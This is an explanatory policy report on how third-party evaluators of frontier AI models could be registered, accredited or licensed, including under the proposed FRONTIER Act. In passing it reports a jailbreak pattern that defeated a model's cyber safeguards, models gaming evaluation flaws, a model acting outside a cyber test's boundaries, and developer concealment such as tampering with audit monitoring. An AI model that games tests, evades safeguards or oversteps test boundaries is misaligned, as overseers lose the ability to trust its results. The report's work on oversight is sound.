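# Accrediting or licensing third-party evaluators of frontier AI models

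## What third-party evaluators do and how others could vouch for them

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's frontier models or audits its safety practices. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, which US laws and bills usually define by training compute above 10^26 operations. Developers test these models themselves, for example to see whether one could help someone make a biological weapon. Many also publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Outsiders can do little to check the test results or whether a developer follows its framework, so third-party evaluators try to check both for them.

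Third-party evaluators' findings are useful only if the evaluators are competent and reasonably independent of the company they assess. In most places, nobody officially confirms either. Legislators, researchers and developers have proposed ways to change that, from a public register to a federal licence, and some US states have begun to legislate.

The proposals are hard to compare at first because "third-party assessment" now covers several kinds of work. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, a survey by the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), uses the phrase for any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify an AI system. This covers at least three jobs: testing a model, auditing whether a company follows its own framework, and judging whether that framework is adequate.

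### Three kinds of assessment

Most third-party work so far has been testing models. In a capability evaluation, testers try to find out the most a model can do for a skilled user. In a safeguard evaluation, they try to break the refusals and filters that stop the model from helping with harmful requests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes four techniques: question sets that software grades automatically, tasks in which the model works through many steps with tools, probing by subject experts, and studies that compare people working with and without the model. Automated tests take a few days, while full expert probing and human studies can take several weeks.

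The most important skill for an evaluator is elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability during a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a cyberattack test in which the British institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher budget. Tests can also overstate a model's ability. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those were excluded.

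Safeguard testing requires an attacker's skills. According to OpenAI, experts in the British institute's work on GPT-5.5 found a single attack pattern that defeated the safeguards across the malicious cyber requests they tried, then built software that reapplied it turn after turn. For both kinds of test, evaluators must at least be able to query the model, preferably before release. Some tests also require a version with fewer safeguards or a record of the model's intermediate reasoning.

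Auditing a company's compliance is closer to ordinary audit work. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an audit could work. The auditor turns the promises in a framework into a list of controls and checks whether the company has put each one in place. The evidence might be organisation charts, internal reports and staff interviews, and in the most thorough version also codebases and monitoring systems. An auditor could do much of this without running tests on a model. The candidates Homewood and colleagues consider include the Big Four accounting firms, law firms, security auditors and specialist AI evaluators. Their minimal option is a Big Four firm alone, and a more ambitious one pairs it with an evaluation firm. The pairing makes sense because an accountant can establish that a company ran the tests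 it promised but may not be able to judge whether the tests were good.

A company can also comply fully with a framework that requires very little, so adequacy is a separate question from compliance. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier developers, prohibits a company from violating its own framework. Schwab argues in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that this rewards companies for writing frameworks they can easily satisfy. She considers adequacy perhaps the most important thing to assess and also the hardest, since no authoritative standard defines an adequate framework.

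Someone judging adequacy has to understand how the harm could happen and whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the leading developers' industry body, describes a related exercise called holistic review. The reviewer takes a claim, such as that a model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons, and traces the argument back through its assumptions to the test results. This requires access to internal reasoning that a company may guard more closely than the model. METR has done this kind of work on Anthropic's risk reports, including a March 2026 review of the company's argument about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Other groups grade companies' published frameworks, mostly without inside information.

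Some researchers would combine these jobs. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose an audit that verifies a company's claims and also evaluates its systems and practices, because a sound test of one component can still mislead about the company's overall risk. Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, finds the combination odd. Producing a fact, such as a test score, and analysing evidence that others have produced seem to Buck to take different skills, with little to gain from putting security testers and overall assessors in the same organisation. Buck's distinction is the more useful starting point for approving evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues partly accommodate it by letting several specialist firms share an audit. Running an excellent biology test is little evidence that a firm can audit a company's release decisions,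 so a useful approval would need to name the job it covers.

### Who does the work today

Quite different kinds of organisation test frontier models. METR, which studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, relies mainly on donations. It takes no money from AI companies, though it does use substantial free access to their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Developers were partners in twelve. For the other three, METR tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on its own initiative, without company involvement.

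Apollo Research looks mainly for deceptive behaviour in models. In January it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and pointed to fast-growing market demand for its evaluations and research (Apollo Research, 2026). Commercial firms such as Irregular and Gray Swan test cyber capabilities or try to break safeguards. Governments also have their own testers, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and both have examined models before release.

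Developers decide which of these organisations to engage, when, and how deeply. The Frontier Model Forum lists three reasons to bring in an outsider: to confirm the company's own assessment, to test a safety claim by a different method, and to supply expertise or staff the company lacks. An evaluator hired only to fill a staffing gap works more like a contractor than an independent reviewer, but a company's report may describe all three kinds of work as external testing.

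Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators almost always work under confidential, individually negotiated contracts that set the scope of their work, their access and their right to publish. They rarely get more than a few weeks for an assessment. Some companies do not name their testers. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions third-party assessment without saying who carried it out. Since then, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have given METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than evaluators had received before, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies did so voluntarily, and they and METR had no established template to work from.

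Third-party evaluators have no general credential that would prove their competence to a regulator or an insurer. The RAISE Act requires developers to describe how they use third parties but does not set qualifications for them. Schwab notes that a developer can meet the requirement with either a rigorous evaluator or a consultant who makes only superficial checks.

Some shared guidance exists. Eight organisations, including METR, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to coordinate on standards. In 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which is aimed at third-party evaluators. It advises on choosing existing tests, running them and checking for faults. It leaves out safeguard testing, human studies and tests of how a model tends to behave, and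 it points to other sources for most of what is specific to testing AI agents. A newcomer who followed it fully could still be unprepared for much of the work that developers now commission.

An incompetent evaluator can also do damage directly. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which a model acted outside the intended boundaries of a cyber test. OpenAI attributed the incidents to the testing configurations and controls, combined with the growing abilities of recent models. Evaluators sometimes run these tests with safeguards deliberately lowered, so anyone vouching for an evaluator would have to examine how it contains models as well as how it measures them.

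### Five forms of approval

Official approval can range from being named on a list to getting permission that is legally required to do the work. The table lists five forms, roughly in order of strictness.

| Form | Whom or what the check covers | Who checks | What happens to those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | An organisation, which supplies required information; little or no test of competence | A public office that keeps the list | The office leaves them off the list, usually until they complete the paperwork |
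| Designation | An organisation, against published criteria | A government body or official | They lack official recognition but may go on working |
| Professional certification | An individual's skills and acceptance of a code of conduct | Usually a professional body | They may not use the title; a later breach of the code can cost them it |
| Accreditation | An organisation's competence and impartiality for a defined kind of assessment | An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK or ANAB in the United States | They may not call that work accredited, but may still offer it unless a law or client insists on accreditation |
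| Licence | An organisation or individual, against conditions set in law | A government authority | They may not do the work at all |

The order is rough because how closely the evaluator is examined and what it loses by failing can vary separately. An accreditation body may examine an organisation closely even though no law requires anyone to seek accreditation, and a government could hand out licences after reading a form. Designation can also start to work like a licence if safety reports count under a statute only when they come from designated evaluators, because an evaluator without designation can still work but loses that market.

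Accreditation can also divide the work more finely than the others can. Each accreditation has a scope, which lists the specific tests or assessments that the accreditation body has found an organisation competent to perform. An evaluator might be accredited only for automated biology tests. This suits the split between testing, compliance and adequacy better than a single general approval would. Professional certification applies to individuals, so a certified person may still work for a firm that has a conflict of interest or lacks the equipment to do the job properly.

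Writers on AI policy do not use these words consistently. Schwab describes accreditation as a system in which an independent body "certifies" assessors, while Brundage and colleagues write about governments accrediting auditors directly. It is safer to judge a scheme by what evaluators must prove, and what they may not do without that proof, than by its name.

### The chain of trust

Approval puts one check on top of another:

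accreditation body → third-party evaluator → developer and its models

An accreditation body examines the staff, methods and independence of the evaluator, which in turn examines the developer or the model. Regulators, customers and members of the public can then rely on the evaluator's report even if they cannot repeat the work themselves. Licensing and designation schemes work the same way, except that a government office replaces the accreditation body.

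The accreditation body confirms that an evaluator can do a certain kind of test properly. It does not vouch for any model, and a competent evaluator may well conclude that a model is dangerous, or that nobody can yet tell. In its 2024 account, the AI Security Institute thought the science too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. That limits what a careful evaluator can promise about a model, but it does not by itself rule out checking which evaluators are careful.

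Oversight of evaluators can also fail. Brundage and colleagues describe the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its authority that Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts, making the developer and the evaluator the same company for most of the aircraft. The regulator also lacked the expertise to understand a flawed flight-control system and classed it as low-risk. An accreditation body that knew less about frontier models than the evaluators it examined would be in a similar position. Oversight is stronger in financial auditing, where a US board inspects the audit firms, but its inspectors have repeatedly found audits that follow procedure and risk missing larger problems.

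Every proposal to approve evaluators therefore has to settle who approves them, against what criteria, and with what consequence. Under Schwab's plan for New York, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services would set up the accreditation. The plan doesn't specify the criteria for competence and independence. The office would write them later with help from bodies such as NIST, the federal standards agency, because Schwab thinks the office lacks the necessary expertise. Developers might keep choosing their own assessors for about 18 months, after which they would have to use accredited ones.

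## Expert designs for approved private verifiers

Legislators who want approved evaluators have mostly borrowed from designs by academics and nonprofits. The best known is the regulatory market, in which a government licenses private organisations to regulate an industry and makes the industry pay them. Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, first set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

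### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue that governments cannot turn laws into technical requirements as fast as AI changes, and that companies can but were not elected to decide how much risk the public should bear. Hadfield and Clark therefore propose that governments decide what regulation must achieve and private regulators compete to work out how to achieve it.

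In their worked example, which covers testing for biological weapons risk, the government announces when it will start licensing red-teaming companies, which attack a model to expose dangerous behaviour. It also sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with one of them. A group of experts judges the applicants against a general principle, roughly that a company's testing should give high confidence that a model does not help non-state actors make dangerous toxins. Developers choose among the licensed companies and may switch later. The government keeps checking the companies' results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

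These private regulators would have more power than today's evaluators. With government authorisation, they could impose requirements on a developer and collect fines.

Licensed regulators are supposed to compete for developers' business on cost and efficiency. The licence is meant to ensure quality, because a regulator that misses the government's required outcomes loses the right to sell its services. A regulator can then win customers only by reaching the same outcomes more cheaply or with less disruption, which gives it a reason to invest in better tools. Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of profit to attract capital, and engineers from AI companies, that a public agency could not. Regulators would also have a reason to expose a rival that cheats.

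The same incentives could push private regulators to become more lenient. An undemanding regulator saves a developer time and money. If the government cannot tell lax testing from efficient testing, lax regulators gain customers and stricter ones must relax or lose business. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger and cite the credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis were legally protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. They propose that the government monitor results and credibly threaten to revoke licences. To do that, it needs its own technical staff and enough other regulators to take on the customers of any it shuts down.

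The remedy looks weaker for frontier models than for some of their other examples. A government can count crashes by self-driving cars and trace an excess to one regulator. It has no similar count of biological weapons attacks, and it would not want to wait for attacks to happen. The expert group would therefore have to judge the tests directly, which requires the scarce expertise that the market was meant to supply. Frontier developers are also few, and Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three could not sustain a competitive market of regulators. They also argue that overseeing five or ten regulators is easier than overseeing a thousand companies, but that advantage mostly disappears with only a handful of companies.

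The design also needs a government that is willing to use its powers. *Both eyes open* (2023) models the market as a game between regulators and AI companies. For simplicity, it assumes that one government sets the regulators' incentives and can force every company to work with at least one regulator. Hadfield and Clark say that their design cannot supply the political will to do this.

### How Fathom developed the IVO model

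Fathom, a US nonprofit that takes no corporate donations, brought the idea to state legislatures. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea from Hadfield to Dean Ball, a former White House official who compared it to bank supervision, and then to Fathom, which wrote model legislation. The article objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers.

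Fathom first called the verifiers multi-stakeholder regulatory organisations. A state's attorney general would license bodies that were sufficiently independent of industry and had technical and legal credibility. AI companies could volunteer for certification, and certified companies would get an affirmative defence against lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even when the claimant's facts are true, but this one would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. A verifier could revoke a company's certification, and the attorney general could revoke the licence of a negligent verifier.

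Fathom replaced Hadfield and Clark's requirement that companies buy oversight with legal protection for those that volunteer for it. This made the plan easier to pass, but it also made lenient verifiers more attractive, because their certificates would bring the same protection as those from strict verifiers.

The verifiers later became independent verification organisations, or IVOs. In the current model, governments set the outcomes and IVOs check whether products meet them. Fathom now describes the legal benefit as either evidence a company can use in court or a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume compliance unless the other side proved otherwise. California's SB 813 and the federal FRONTIER Act both use versions of the model.

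Fathom has at times made stronger claims about the benefits of competition than Hadfield and Clark do. Its summary of a February 2026 workshop, *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, says that competition between IVOs drives a "race to the top" on evaluations. That would require customers who want demanding tests and can recognise them, but the same summary reports that industry demand for independent assurance is still too weak.

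By June 2026, Fathom relied less on the market to address the gravest risks. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be mandatory for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, and voluntary for harms to people and property. It says a competitive marketplace suits voluntary verification better than mandatory verification, and leaves open whether there should be one IVO or several. IVOs would have to examine models with their own tools and methods, not just check a company's paperwork. With less competition, more would depend on how well the licensing office chose and supervised IVOs.

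### Proposals that start from auditing and testing

Other researchers began with auditors and testers. In 2022, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and co-authors drew on practice in other industries to propose outside audits of AI systems and a body to oversee the auditors. They wrote before ChatGPT was released, so their proposal was not about today's frontier models, but later designs have also included an oversight body.

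*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues connected to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that the choice of who develops a test should depend on the risk. It recommends that government institutes develop tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, because the work could require classified information and extensive access to the model. For studies of how much a model helps people using unclassified information, it recommends funding several outside groups. On this view, even a highly competent private evaluator would be the wrong choice for some work.

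The memo suggests that public bodies consider accrediting third-party evaluators after reviewing their internal governance and their adherence to certain standards, which it does not name. Accreditation would be an official endorsement, and evaluators without it could still work, since the aim is to increase the number of evaluators. Government institutes could also negotiate access to models on evaluators' behalf, which might make evaluators less dependent on contracts with developers.

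### Frontier AI Auditing

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for approving auditors. The lead organisation is AVERI, a nonprofit founded by Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists Fathom among AVERI's funders. The co-authors include people from Fathom, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. They did not all endorse every claim, but some work for organisations that could seek the accreditation the paper recommends.

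In the paper, an audit is a systematic examination of a company by a qualified party, who gathers evidence to assure others that the company's statements are accurate or that it meets relevant standards. A frontier AI audit also requires deep, secure access to non-public information. Most outside testing today does not qualify, because evaluators see only what ordinary users see.

They argue for auditing the whole company to avoid what they call abstraction errors, or judging the whole from one part. An auditor might show that a public chatbot is well controlled but miss a riskier model that staff use internally. The company might also give the chatbot a new tool after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the product in use.

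To show how much a given audit can support, they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; queries to several model versions and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; concealment | One evaluation organisation or a small team |
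| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper model access, internal documents and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors if needed |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full model access and authority to examine any concern | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several accredited auditors, whose work an oversight body can inspect |
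| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks that assume the company may be cheating, including unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, such as hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware supply chains | Accredited lead auditors, probably with government involvement |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 and AAL-3 in early 2027 at best. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the levels above AAL-2 several million dollars a year.

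Accreditation starts at AAL-2, so new organisations could gain experience on smaller audits before seeking approval. The drawback is that AAL-1 auditors, who largely take the company's statements at face value, would also face the lightest independence rules.

The rules are stricter at the higher levels. A lead auditor should hold no direct shares in the company, and other team members should disclose any they hold. Audit firms should avoid relying on one client for a material share of revenue, keep consulting separate, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers. Other fields often set the limit for a single client at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that firms could stay below those limits with so few frontier developers. When several firms share an audit, the lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit.

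Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for both people and organisations. Individuals would earn professional certification by showing basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add specialties such as biosecurity or capability evaluation. Organisations could earn accreditation based on their certified staff and quality management. People without a credential could still do limited work, such as technical analysis, which would help train new auditors. Brundage and colleagues also want to recruit academics, including graduate students, through extra training.

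A nonprofit would oversee the auditors. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. The nonprofit would set standards, subject to final government approval, and inspect auditors' work. It could also fine auditors, revoke their credentials or refer serious cases for enforcement. As a nonprofit, it could pay more than the government does, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. Several governments might appoint its board members, and many of them should come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

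One inspection method they suggest is to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This would test competence more directly than a review of qualifications, though two auditors trained in the same flawed method could reach the same wrong conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues ask the "AI evaluation ecosystem" to establish the accreditation programme but also give the oversight body power to accredit, without explaining how the two would divide the work. They also note that current laws give an auditor few substantive safety standards to apply. Hadfield and Clark would have the government set the required outcomes, while Brundage and colleagues mention similar proposals but do not commit to one.

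### Evaluators' own standards

Evaluators have begun to write common rules without waiting for legislation. Transluce's event page for the launch of the *AI Evaluator Forum* promised a new standard for independent evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, that standard, AEF-1, prohibits payment that depends on results, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest such as financial dependence, and protects their freedom to choose methods. It also covers disclosure of who did the evaluation and any limits on their access and right to publish. These conditions support honest work, but they don't ensure that an evaluator's tests are good.

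Publishing a standard does not show that evaluators follow it. Brundage and colleagues wanted funders to support independent watchdogs whose work would include checking whether assessments meet AEF-1.

The wider assurance field is still far from having common practices. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, says she has to help define good performance in every engagement. Shea Brown, head of the audit firm BABL AI, says clients cannot tell which providers can do the work, and accreditation is the first infrastructure he would build. Both mainly discuss AI products in particular business settings, so their experience is weaker evidence about the small group that tests frontier models. Government institutes wrote the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so it does not show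 agreement among evaluators.

### How the designs differ

| Design | Who approves | Main criteria | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | A government licensing agency | Whether the regulator's methods achieve outcomes set by government | Developers must buy from a licensed regulator |
| Fathom, first version | A state attorney general | Independence from industry; technical and legal credibility | Certification by a licensed body gives developers a legal defence |
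| Fathom, June 2026 | A government licensing authority | Expertise, independence and ability to verify government-set outcomes | Verification is mandatory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for other harms |
| Thurnherr and colleagues | Public bodies | Sound internal governance; adherence to standards | Official endorsement; others may keep working |
| Brundage and colleagues | An accreditation programme and a nonprofit oversight body | Certified staff, quality management and independence | Accreditation for AAL-2 and above, and possibly for government contracts |
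| AEF-1 | No official approver | Independence, disclosure and freedom of method | No legal consequence |

A bad approval decision can do more damage when approval has stronger consequences. If a public body endorses a weak evaluator under Thurnherr and colleagues' proposal, developers can still hire a better one. Under Hadfield and Clark's design, every developer must buy from a licensed company, so the same mistake gives the weak evaluator a share of that market, and the cheapest licensed option may well be the weakest. Yet for frontier models, Hadfield and Clark leave the initial criteria to an expert group, which would refine them as it gained experience with the first licensed companies.

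## A federal licence under the FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would apply Hadfield and Clark's idea of licensed private regulators by creating a federal licence for evaluators. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act on 23 July 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists four co-sponsors, two from each party. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the largest AI developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The bill was still in committee in September 2026.

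The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that the same two sponsors released in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page text that also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, the draft expanded an Illinois bill's requirement for independent audits into twice-yearly audits of large developers by licensed IVOs. The July bill keeps the twice-yearly cycle for the biggest companies and requires a lighter check for the others.

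### Which developers need which check

The bill sorts developers into tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below it. The financial thresholds apply to the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents | None required |
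| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Yearly compliance audit by a competent third party, without a licence |
| Very large | Has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | All of the above | The yearly audit and ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The yearly audit covers compliance, including any material departures from the framework and the company's internal controls. The IVO judges whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are adequate.

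A compliance auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But no official verifies in advance that the auditor meets these requirements. If a developer chose an unqualified auditor, the Attorney General would probably have to notice and sue the developer, which could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The developer may also restrict the auditor's note-taking and require it to read documents on site, whereas the developer's security rules for an IVO must be reasonable and narrowly tailored.

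King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, supports the bill but finds a gap in its top tier. A developer must pass both financial thresholds to enter that tier, so a laboratory with no revenue could spend well over $10 billion without needing an IVO. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the total, so the tier would include some laboratories with a rich parent company, although the bill's definition of an affiliate, read literally, covers only control "through an intermediary".

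King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, also objects that the bill lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms let a developer reach dangerous capabilities with fewer than 10^26 operations, the bill would not cover its model. King suggests letting officials move the threshold in either direction and covering any model that scores high enough on designated tests.

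### Getting the licence

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licences. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules, with public notice and comment.

An applicant would submit a plan setting out the tests, metrics and methods it would use to judge a developer. The plan would also cover how the applicant would prescribe and check fixes, how it would keep its methods current, which subcontractors it would use, and the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors.

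Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the list of findings breaks off after an "and". The drafters may have meant to include a third finding.

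Independence from the whole industry is a broader test than independence from one client. An IVO's income would presumably come mostly from the few developers that must hire one, so the rules would have to specify how an organisation can depend on those fees and still count as independent. The rules must at least make IVOs report their funding sources and examine their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. A strict definition of independence could exclude evaluators that already sell tests to developers, even though these evaluators are among the few organisations with relevant experience.

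The finding about the plan is impossible to satisfy if taken literally, because an IVO's plan cannot ensure that a model is acceptably safe. An IVO can find weaknesses and recommend fixes, but only the developer can make them. In practice, the Under Secretary would have to ask whether the plan is good enough to detect and report problems. The bill also doesn't require applicants to show, on a real or practice assessment, that their staff can do what the plan describes. The Under Secretary could add that condition in the rules.

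The rules must include procedures for forming expert panels on specific catastrophic risks to advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. Specialists in biological weapons, for instance, could judge whether an applicant's proposed biology tests are sound. The panels' advice would not bind the Under Secretary, and the bill does not specify who would sit on them or when the Under Secretary must consult them.

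The licence covers only the IVO's job. METR, Apollo Research and others could keep testing models for developers without one. They could also work as subcontractors to an IVO if they met the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The IVO would remain responsible for the whole assessment.

### Losing the licence

The Under Secretary must revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

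- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified do not achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation.
- Advances in technology have made its methods obsolete.
- The IVO has failed to meet its other obligations under the bill's verification section.

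An IVO keeps its licence despite the ground about verified models if it can show that it reported the weakness and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure happened because the developer did not carry them out.

Suppose an IVO accepts a developer's safeguards against biological misuse, and an outsider later finds an easy way around them that leaves the model below the standard. The exception protects the IVO's licence if it had reported the weakness and the developer ignored it. But the exception does not cover reasonable mistakes, so if the IVO missed the weakness, the Under Secretary must revoke its licence, even if it used the best available methods and nobody else had spotted the flaw.

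That gives an IVO a strong reason to search hard for problems. It also gives the IVO a reason to protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness with a fix for each, which could make the important findings hard to spot.

Losing the licence is the main penalty an IVO would face. The bill sets no fines for IVOs and makes them immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, though the licensing rules could add milder corrective steps. An Under Secretary with only two or three IVOs to rely on might hesitate to make a finding that forces one out. The bill has no transition period for developers whose IVO loses its licence, so they would have to find another IVO immediately or break the law.

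### One assessment from report to filing

Suppose an IVO finishes an assessment report on 1 March. It must send the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot keep bad news from the government. If everyone used all the time available, the steps would be as follows.

| Date | Who acts | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | IVO | Sends its findings and recommended fixes |
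| 15 March | Developer | Tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do about them |
| 22 March | IVO | Gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 31 March | Developer | Files its framework, a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion with the Under Secretary; publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |
| 1 September | IVO | Sends its next report |

Six months is the longest permitted gap between reports, and the IVO may choose to report more often.

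New information can also require the IVO to send a report between its regular ones. If the IVO decided on 10 May that a newly discovered ability had made its March conclusion wrong, it would have until 17 May to send a supplemental report. The developer would have seven days to respond and the IVO seven more to give its opinion. The developer would then have until 7 June to file its response and the opinion with the Under Secretary.

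If the IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals.

The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce an IVO's findings or to follow up a critical safety incident. Another LessWrong post, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, notes that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm. A developer that lost control of a model could therefore face a new assessment before anyone was hurt.

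Reports are not timed to model releases, so a developer could release a new model on 2 March and the next regular report might not arrive until September. The IVO would have to report sooner only if the new model undermined its earlier conclusions or the Under Secretary asked.

The bill also doesn't directly require a developer to adopt the IVO's recommendations. A developer can be fined for refusing access, missing a filing or misrepresenting what it has done. If it openly rejects the advice, the IVO can issue an adverse opinion, which the developer must include in its filing to the Under Secretary. The developer must publish the original report, but not that opinion. The licensing rules must address "circumstances mandating corrective action", and an Under Secretary might try to use them to make developers follow recommendations. But the phrase appears among provisions on overseeing IVOs,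 so a developer could dispute that reading.

Germer (2026), in the opinion column for accountants *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made as the work happens. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years, but it doesn't list what a developer must record while training and testing a model. An IVO could interview staff and inspect systems, but it would still depend partly on what the company had chosen to record.

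### How much risk is acceptable

IVOs would measure developers against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon, engaging in serious misconduct without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

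The definition has no common unit for benefits and risks. Suppose an IVO estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model will contribute to an attack that kills 10,000 people, which is ten expected deaths. If the developer predicts that the model will save several hundred lives by speeding up medical research, the mitigation could count as acceptable. Another IVO could give more weight to the worst case, or doubt the medical forecast, and reach the opposite conclusion without breaking any rule in the bill.

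The standard also allows a more useful model to pose more risk. A developer would not have to halve the risk, even if it could do so cheaply, as long as the benefits already outweighed it. An IVO chosen for its skill at testing safeguards would also need a way to check forecasts of economic and medical benefits.

King praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute, since today's criteria may soon be outdated as models change, and Fathom supports the bill partly for the same reason. This is a good argument for leaving test methods open, but a weaker one for leaving the acceptable level of danger open, because that is mainly a political judgement, which Hadfield and Clark reserved for governments. The Under Secretary could narrow the range of danger levels an IVO could accept through the minimum requirements for assessments. Without such limits, an IVO could satisfy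 its clients with generous estimates of benefits, and the Under Secretary would struggle to prove that it had done anything wrong.

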